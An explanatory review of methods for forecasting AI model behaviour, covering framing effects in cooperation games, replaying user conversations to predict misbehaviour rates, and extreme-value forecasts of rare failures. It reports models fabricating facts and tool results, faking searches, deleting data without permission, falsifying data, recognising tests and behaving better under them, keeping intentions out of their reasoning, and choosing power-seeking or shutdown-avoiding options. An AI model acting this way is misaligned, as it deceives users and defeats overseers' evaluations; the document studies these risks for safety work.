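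The shares depend on the prompts the researchers picked. Some of the ten included instructions to be a creative person or to avoid obvious ideas, which are likely to change originality, while others only added spelling mistakes. None included a request for more or fewer ideas, which helps explain why prompts had little effect on fluency. Haase and colleagues also report an interval of only 40.3% to 41.6% for the model's share of originality, but they calculated it by resampling responses from the same 12 models, so it doesn't show how much the share would change with 12 others.

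In the study of self-reports, the share of variance explained by differences between models also varied by behaviour. When the questionnaire was in the same conversation, this share was more than 80% on both honesty measures, 54% in the card game and 29% in sycophancy.

Sometimes most of the error comes from the scoring. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses from four chatbots. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and disagreement between judges about particular responses contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design,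 with five wordings and eight repetitions, would reduce the error by a further 5% at 120 times the original cost.

Messing studied error in an average rating, not differences between models, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for the plastic bottle. But a developer who uses a judge model to decide whether an agent broke an agreement should include several judges in the pilot.

### Framing in cooperation games

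Cooperation may depend on context much more than creativity does. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a choice between two options. Anyone who picks A survives, while anyone who picks B survives only if enough other people pick B. One wording starts with the individual's own survival, and the other describes what happens to the group when a majority picks each option. Each model answered each wording 20 times, always in a new conversation.

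Models picked B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. Wang and Zhang treat B as the cooperative choice, which is debatable because everyone also survives if everyone picks A. Still, the shift is striking because the consequences are essentially the same under both wordings.

The ranking of the families changed as well. DeepSeek models were the most likely to pick B with the first wording, at 25%, and the least likely with the second, at 35%. Mistral models went from 0% to 100%. Across the 11 families, the rates under the two wordings correlate at −.57. When a test has only two contexts, the estimate of M is the covariance between them, or zero if the covariance is negative. These figures show no sign of a general tendency to pick B that distinguishes one family from another.

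Such a tendency may still exist. DeepSeek contributed only three models, and without them the correlation is about −.25. Six families never picked B with the first wording, which leaves little variation to correlate. One dilemma in two wordings is also a very small sample of contexts.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with ten sizes of payoff, five languages and a one-line persona for each player. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the strategic problem unchanged, so in theory it shouldn't affect a player who cares only about the payoffs. But it changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions in different models. Most of the variance came from differences between models and from how each model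 reacted to the size of the payoffs.

Personas could also backfire. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more after "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after "You are cooperative". The language results are harder to interpret, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. Han, Huynh and colleagues conclude that cooperation measures "should not be treated as fixed model traits".

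For the developer of the purchasing agent, the most relevant change may be from a bare table of points to a realistic story. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models in realistic scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken. Adding explicit payoffs made self-interested equilibrium play 7.7 percentage points more common and choices that were best for the group 10.6 points less common. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, models defected about 91% of the time on average. A test made of such games would leave many models with cooperation scores near zero, and could miss differences that appear when the scenario includes a named supplier and a late delivery.

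Changing the story around a task doesn't necessarily change how models rank. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. When the researchers rewrote the game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated much more than o1-mini. The comparison covers two models and a single run of the rewritten version.

### From games to later work

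A cooperation score could be stable across contexts and still fail to predict anything useful. The closest thing to a validity study is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). The researchers had 41 open models play six economic games, with ten copies of a model in each game. Teams of agents running on the same models then analysed scientific datasets on a shared budget and wrote reports. The researchers could check these reports because they had generated the data themselves.

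In one of the games, everyone's payoff depends on the player who makes the least effort. Models that chose higher effort in this game later produced more accurate reports. Behaviour in the games also predicted the quality and completeness of the reports, and the associations remained after Kumar and colleagues controlled for other factors, including general ability. The games typically took 38 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than the scientific work.

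This is encouraging, and 41 models is a large sample for the field, though they come from only 12 families. But the choice of game matters a lot. Models played close to the best joint outcome 64% of the time in the effort game and 0.5% of the time in a game about sharing a common resource. The scientific teams also shared a goal, whereas a purchasing agent deals with suppliers who want a higher price. A model might work hard for its team by misleading the suppliers.

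The reports were also a benchmark that the researchers built, not work for customers. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between models' scores in cooperation games and their recorded behaviour after release. Such a study would need logs from many models doing similar work, and those logs belong to competing companies.

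## Forecasting a model's misbehaviour rates from replayed conversations

Each of those companies can still study its own logs, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

The forecast was made by giving the new model real conversations that users had started with its predecessor, rather than a questionnaire or a game, and counting the bad replies. It gives a rate for each kind of misbehaviour, such as 20 cases per 100,000 replies, which a validity coefficient can't provide.

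### The five steps

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and a grader model applies it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
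5. After release, the same grader applies the same prompts to real conversations with the new model.

The developer of the purchasing agent could take last month's supplier conversations, cut each one off at a message from the supplier, let the new model answer, and count the answers that go back on an agreement.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The misbehaviour rates therefore describe only part of what the models do.

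The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones six weeks later. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

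### Forecasts and outcomes

The table shows seven of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts (the model's own reasoning indicates the claim is untrue) | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Invented or misstated tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
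| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The forecasts cover 20 categories for each of three models, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates. The two rates correlate at .91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 might mean an actual rate of 15 or about 7.

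Williams and colleagues compared replay with a method OpenAI already used, a set of difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. These prompts cover nine of the disallowed-content categories. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

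The gap between replay and the difficult prompts is smaller than those percentages suggest. Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the difficult prompts in 7. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 comparisons matter too. Replay was right in 20 of them and the difficult prompts in 16.

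A cheaper method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. This was hard to beat. Replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = .66 for the hypothesis that replay is better). If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score for a category is

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

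Lower scores are better. Under this scoring rule, a good forecaster has no reason to report anything but its honest estimate, but common misbehaviours affect the average far more than rare ones. Replay lost by more on fabricated facts than it did over all 20 categories combined, so it would have come out ahead without that category. It had come out ahead (p = .20) before the researchers corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7. Because the result depends so heavily on one category, it is weak evidence for or against replay.

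Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was closer than last period's rates in eight. Among the other nine, it was closer in three. The first comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong when there was a large change, but large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. Last period's rates also can't reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, and they would be a poor guide to a model trained in a very different way.

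### The 21-fold miss

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, which is encouraging, but this is only one example and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

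To find out why forecasts go wrong, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, after its release. That gives a third rate between the forecast and the outcome:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / actual)

The first factor measures the error from using GPT-5.2's conversations, because only the conversations differ while the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The second measures how far the simulated environment departs from the real one, because the model and the conversations come from the same release. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

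Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve customers, and say they have since fixed this.

If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but there is little evidence so far. In the system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI compared replayed and real conversations with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of 1.5 from the environment alone. Some of the errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't check them fairly because the simulation had changed. So when GPT-5.6 came out, the method had been tested blind only once, on GPT-5.4.

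The actual rate also varies over time. For the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, partly because OpenAI adjusted the product's instructions while a release was in use.

A more basic limitation is that OpenAI tested its own models with its own grader, GPT-5 Thinking. The grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two doesn't reveal mistakes it makes in both. If it misses half of all invented search results before and after release, the forecast will match the measured rate, but the true rate will be twice as high. Several categories also depend on the grader reading the model's private reasoning, and detection would fail if a model learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning. Outside researchers can't repeat the study because they have neither the logs nor the private reasoning.

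### Why .91 is not comparable with .42

The .42 for structured interviews is a correlation across applicants, all judged on the same criterion, while the .91 is a correlation mainly across kinds of misbehaviour, in three closely related models. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI models are much more predictable than people.

Kinds of misbehaviour differ enormously in how common they are. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Any forecaster who knows roughly which problems are common and which are rare will get a high correlation. Let s be the standard deviation of the actual rates in powers of ten, and e the standard deviation of the forecast errors on the same scale. If the errors are unrelated to the rates,

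r = s / √(s² + e²)

If the base-10 logarithms of the actual rates have a standard deviation (s) of 1 and the forecast errors have a standard deviation (e) of 0.4, the correlation (r) between forecast and actual log rates is about .93. An error of 0.4 on this scale is a factor of 2.5, so a developer who forecast 20 cases per 100,000 could easily see 8 or 50. If the developer uses equally accurate forecasts to compare models on one kind of misbehaviour, and the models' log rates have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the correlation falls to .45.

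The same is true of GPT-5.4. Across the 20 categories, its forecast rates correlate with its actual rates at about .88 on the logarithmic scale. GPT-5.2's old rates, which contain no information about GPT-5.4, correlate with those actual rates almost as well, at about .87.

Predicting changes in rates is a harder test than predicting the rates themselves, because it removes the lasting differences between categories. In the 27 comparisons that Williams and colleagues list for disallowed content, the changes replay predicted correlate with the actual changes at about .60. This suggests that replay adds information, but the sample is small and comes entirely from one developer's successive models.

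In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private logs with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these with five OpenAI models. For each of 18 categories of misbehaviour, they ranked the models by their rate on WildChat and by their rate in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was .57, which is the nearest thing to a validity coefficient for this method.

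This is a correlation across test-takers, but there are only five, and they are closely related models. A rank correlation from five models is mostly noise, so only the average over 18 categories is worth using. The study also has an advantage that few human studies share, because the criterion for each model is a rate over some 200,000 conversations or more. By contrast, a risk instrument for offenders has to predict whether one person commits another crime.

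### Averaging over many acts

Psychologists have argued about this advantage for decades. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that personality scores rarely correlated above about .30 with behaviour, and many readers concluded that traits hardly mattered. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that most of the studies had tried to predict a single act, which is a very unreliable measure of anyone. In four studies, he found that averages of people's behaviour became highly stable as he included more days, and could then correlate well with personality questionnaires.

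The arithmetic is an extension of Spearman's. Suppose a test correlates at r with any single act, and any two acts correlate at ρ with each other, in both cases across test-takers. Averaging n acts leaves the covariance with the test unchanged, but it shrinks the variance of the criterion from 1 to (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n, because much of what is peculiar to each act cancels out. So

correlation with the average = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

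With r = .10 and ρ = .04, the test looks almost useless for predicting a single act. The table shows how well it predicts as the criterion covers more acts.

| Acts in the average | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | .10 |
| 10 | .27 |
| 100 | .45 |
| 1,000 | .49 |
| No limit | .50 |

Most of the gain comes in the first hundred acts, and the correlation cannot exceed r / √ρ. We would expect correlations as low as .10 and .04 for uncommon acts, for the same reason that an AUC of .72 corresponds to a very small correlation when an offence is rare.

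A supervisor's rating is also a kind of average, since it sums up a year of work, but it has much more random error than a rate calculated from hundreds of thousands of separately scored conversations. The .42 for interviews is already corrected for that error, so averaging over many conversations gives the developer less of an advantage over that figure than over the uncorrected correlations in hiring studies.

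None of this makes single acts more predictable. In the example, the test still correlates at only .10 with what a model does in the next conversation, however many earlier conversations the developer has averaged. A firm that runs a purchasing agent across 100,000 orders cares about the agent's average behaviour, but the test is nearly useless to a supplier with one order at stake.

Averages also don't show where failures occur. GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking was about 0.035% of all replies. If every case fell within the 1% of replies in which the model had a calculation to do and access to a browser, the rate there would be 3.5%, and users who often need calculations, such as accountants, would encounter the problem far more than others. An overall rate can also stay flat while failures rise for one group of users and fall for another. Unless the grader records how serious each case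 was, the rate counts a small lie and a disastrous one equally.

Mischel and Philip Peake made a related objection to Epstein in 1982. They found that averaging repeated observations of the same behaviour showed how stable it was over time, but students who were conscientious in one kind of situation were not much more conscientious in others. Similarly, rerunning one conversation with an AI model is not a substitute for sampling new ones. A rate averaged over a random sample of real conversations summarises that mixture of conversations well, but it may no longer apply if the mixture changes, for example because the product gains a new tool or a new kind of customer.

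### A sample of the job

Paul Wernimont and John Campbell argued in 1968 that employers should rely less on *signs* and more on *samples*. A sign is evidence of a trait that may affect performance, such as a conscientiousness score. A sample is some of the work itself, or something close to it, such as a typing test for a typist. Employers who use signs have to be right both that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters for the job, while those who use samples only have to be right that people do in the test roughly what they will do at work.

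Evidence from human testing broadly supports them. In the revised estimates, work samples and structured interviews, which often ask how an applicant would handle problems on the job, predict performance better than conscientiousness questionnaires do. The advantage is limited, since work samples predict performance only about as well as tests of general mental ability.

Replay is a work sample, but a much larger one than any employer could collect. An applicant might spend an hour on three or four tasks, while a new model can answer hundreds of thousands of real requests before deployment. The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, is a sign. To predict behaviour from it, the developer of the purchasing agent has to assume that the game measures cooperativeness and that cooperativeness determines how the agent treats suppliers.

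The evidence that samples are better for AI models is indirect, though, because Williams and colleagues didn't test whether a questionnaire or game could have predicted the same rates. Their difficult prompts also came from real conversations, so they compared a representative sample of the work with a sample of its hardest parts.

Forecasts were less accurate when they were based on WildChat conversations, which differ somewhat from the ones the researchers wanted to predict. The WildChat conversations are two to three years older, and about two thirds of those in the study contain no more than two user messages. In 3%, the user only says hello. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, when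 guessing would give 50%.

In the companion study, misbehaviour rates estimated from public WildChat conversations correlated with real rates at .65 across categories and models. Sheahan and Carroll found that raw errors were about 37 times as large in six categories involving tool use and longer tasks as in the other categories. An outside auditor with only public data can therefore learn something about ordinary chat, but very little about an AI agent that makes purchases.

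Even replay from recent logs doesn't test how the new model handles a whole conversation, because it writes only one reply and its predecessor wrote all the earlier ones. It's like judging an applicant by asking her to finish other people's phone calls. This may matter, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that earlier text in a conversation can reverse a model's tendency to give in to a user. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't improve their forecasts in early trials, but they were forecasting replies in ChatGPT, not the outcome of a negotiation.

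Tools are a bigger obstacle, because a developer can't let an untested purchasing agent place orders and edit records on live systems. Instead, a second model can invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge may still have missed differences that the tested model would notice.

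### Tests that the test-taker recognises

Job applicants know when they are taking a test. In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues pooled studies that compared applicants with people with no job at stake. Applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on both conscientiousness and emotional stability. Psychologists attribute most of that gap to faking, though some of it may be real.

If all applicants exaggerate equally, faking doesn't change their ranking. In practice some people fake more than others, and psychologists still disagree about how much this reduces a test's predictive validity.

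A forecast of a rate can be wrong even if every model behaves better under test by the same factor. If a model breaks 1% of its agreements when it recognises a test and 3% with real suppliers, a forecast based on those tests will be too low by a factor of three.

Models are very good at recognising traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave a separate instance of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The tests included mathematics problems, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. In every group of tests, this detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as evaluations. It recognised many of them by their exam-style questions or by requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, mostly ones in which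 people were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

Replayed conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones. OpenAI gives the detector's rate for them as 5.1%. This may be the clearest advantage of replay over other tests. Employers can't easily test job applicants without their noticing, though a shop can check on its existing staff by sending a mystery customer.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested, or act differently, while taking one. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They found such statements in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI writes elsewhere that this awareness has already affected alignment test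 results. A bare prisoner's dilemma is presumably about as easy to recognise as an exam question.

Replay is less convincing with coding agents, because simulated tools give them more signs that the session isn't real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 runs by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 9.6% of tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had worked on the original sessions, so the 0.76% isn't a clean baseline. In a comparison like the one that gave 49.5%, the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time.

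If Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, its advantage over Sol should shrink when tasks that raised this suspicion are removed. OpenAI removed every task in which either model's written reasoning mentioned such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, but the filter misses any suspicion that a model did not write down. OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

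Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

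## Forecasting rare behaviour across billions of requests

Replaying a few hundred thousand conversations gives a usable estimate of the average rate of faults that occur several times per 100,000 replies. Much rarer faults can still matter in a model that millions of people use. Suppose a worker and a model both make a serious mistake once in a million decisions. A worker who makes 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of ever making the mistake, while a model that handles a billion requests will make it about 1,000 times.

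Ordinary testing can't rule out a fault like this. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So a developer who sees no failures in 10,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million.

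In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to forecast a model's worst failures over up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested.

### Why an average score says little about rare failures

A model's average failure rate over all its future requests determines how many failures to expect. But a test score is an average over only the requests in the test, which may not include the ones the model fails on. If a model always fails on one request in a million and never on any other, it has a 99% chance of a perfect score on a test of 10,000 randomly chosen requests.

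Two models with the same score can also differ in their rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave only its most probable answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

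A validity coefficient for single conversations is almost useless for forecasting rare failures. Even a test with an AUC of .72, like the violence risk instruments, would correlate only about .0008 with a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. Counting failures over a billion requests would give a much better criterion, but the test score would still have to reflect differences in rare failures, and most averages mainly reflect ordinary requests.

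### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that the model's answer to it will show a given behaviour. A single answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so the developer of the purchasing agent estimated this probability by running the same supplier conversation 3,000 times. Some queries are much more likely to cause a failure than others, and elicitation probabilities can show this even before any failure has occurred.

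The more queries a model receives, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues estimate how quickly this risk grows. They first convert each elicitation probability, p, to a score:

score = −ln(−ln(p))

A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S be the share of queries that score above a given value. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line:

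ln(S) = a × score + b

They estimate a, which is negative, and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

score(n) = −(ln(n) + b) / a

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose the developer tests 1,000 supplier conversations. The agent has a one in a million chance of breaking an agreement in the tenth-riskiest conversation and a one in 10,000 chance in the riskiest. Written as powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −6 and −4. A straight line on the scale above means that the riskiest conversation's exponent shrinks in size by the same proportion, here a third, each time the number of conversations grows tenfold.

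| Conversations | Chance of failure in the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail on this scale. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how regularly a model's errors fall with more training. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but forecasters still have to check the fit against data.

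The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the *behaviour frequency*, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

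### How close the forecasts came

For the misuse tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely two Claude models and their untuned base versions were to give harmful information. For the other tests, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the role of an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown, or copy itself or important information elsewhere.

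They forecast from random samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against larger samples, usually of 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test, so it extrapolated from average behaviour instead of from the ten riskiest queries. They report the average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Error, extreme-value method | Error, baseline |
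|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful information | Risk of the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Harmful information | Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Harmful information | Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned choices | Risk of the worst query | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The baseline's enormous errors on behaviour frequency are good evidence that a model's average behaviour predicts its rare behaviour poorly. The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 47, is still large. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights that 86% of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The paper's figure for its main set of worst-query forecasts is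 lower, at 72%. If the 47-fold average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average.

The method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. A developer would usually prefer overestimates, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because many cases were easy. In these, some system prompts in the test had already pushed the model towards the misaligned option more than half the time, leaving little to forecast. In cases where no prompt had done so, the average error rose to about 1.5 times, against 1.9 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when carrying out a task.

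Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so in most of the misuse tests the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of one key word in it, directly from the model's word probabilities. This misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for the key word. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, half the error from assuming that the worst query in the test was the worst there would ever be. However, they covered at most 10,000 queries.

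No test came close to a billion requests. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching such numbers would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This seems too optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a step of six powers of ten, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000.

The slope of the line matters a lot over that distance. In the purchasing agent example, the exponent shrank by a third with each tenfold increase, which implies that about one conversation in 2.4 billion makes the agent fail at least half the time. If the exponent really shrank by a quarter, the figure would be about one in a trillion. The two slopes differ by about 30%, which is roughly the standard error of even an ideal estimate from ten data points.

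### Requests that the test never sampled

The forecast also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both at random from one collection, and left changes in the distribution to later work.

Even random sampling from the right distribution can miss a rare kind of request. Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to a kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none of them, whereas a billion requests will contain about 10,000. If the test contains none, its ten riskiest queries provide no information about the requests that will cause the worst failures.

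Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method independently and found that this problem can make it greatly underestimate risk. They attribute part of its error to sampling noise, which on average makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one in 1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is on average rarer than that, closer to one in 1,800. Another part comes from curvature. If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low. Rare kinds of input missing from the test make the forecast too low.

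They also tried the method on real user prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. For one small Qwen model, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum picked that example to show a large error, but it involved only an eightfold increase in prompts.

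The queries may explain the difference from the original results. In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than prompts from thousands of real users. That similarity would make a straight line unusually likely to fit under the original conditions.

The forecast became even less accurate when the kind of request changed after the test. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the later prompts from the other types. The average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different extremes in a large enough deployment.

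A high forecast is therefore more informative than a low one. If the riskiest supplier conversations get worse quickly as the developer tests more conversations, the developer has good reason to fix the agent before release. A low forecast is reassuring only about the kinds of supplier in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the squared error about threefold. Without safeguards, training made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest chance of leaking a password from about 11% to over 50%. So far they have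 trained only models with up to 8 billion weights. A model trained on a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

### Users who search for failures

The forecasts treat each query as a random draw, but someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If a query has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

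*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) examines how to predict success over many attempts from a small number of samples. Researchers had often fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes for this problem too. Kazdan and colleagues show that such a line can forecast badly because it can follow a pattern that dominates at first but fades as attempts accumulate. They got better predictions by estimating how the chance of success varies across prompts. Their method still assumes that every attempt at a given prompt has the same chance of success, so it doesn't account for users who learn from the model's refusals.

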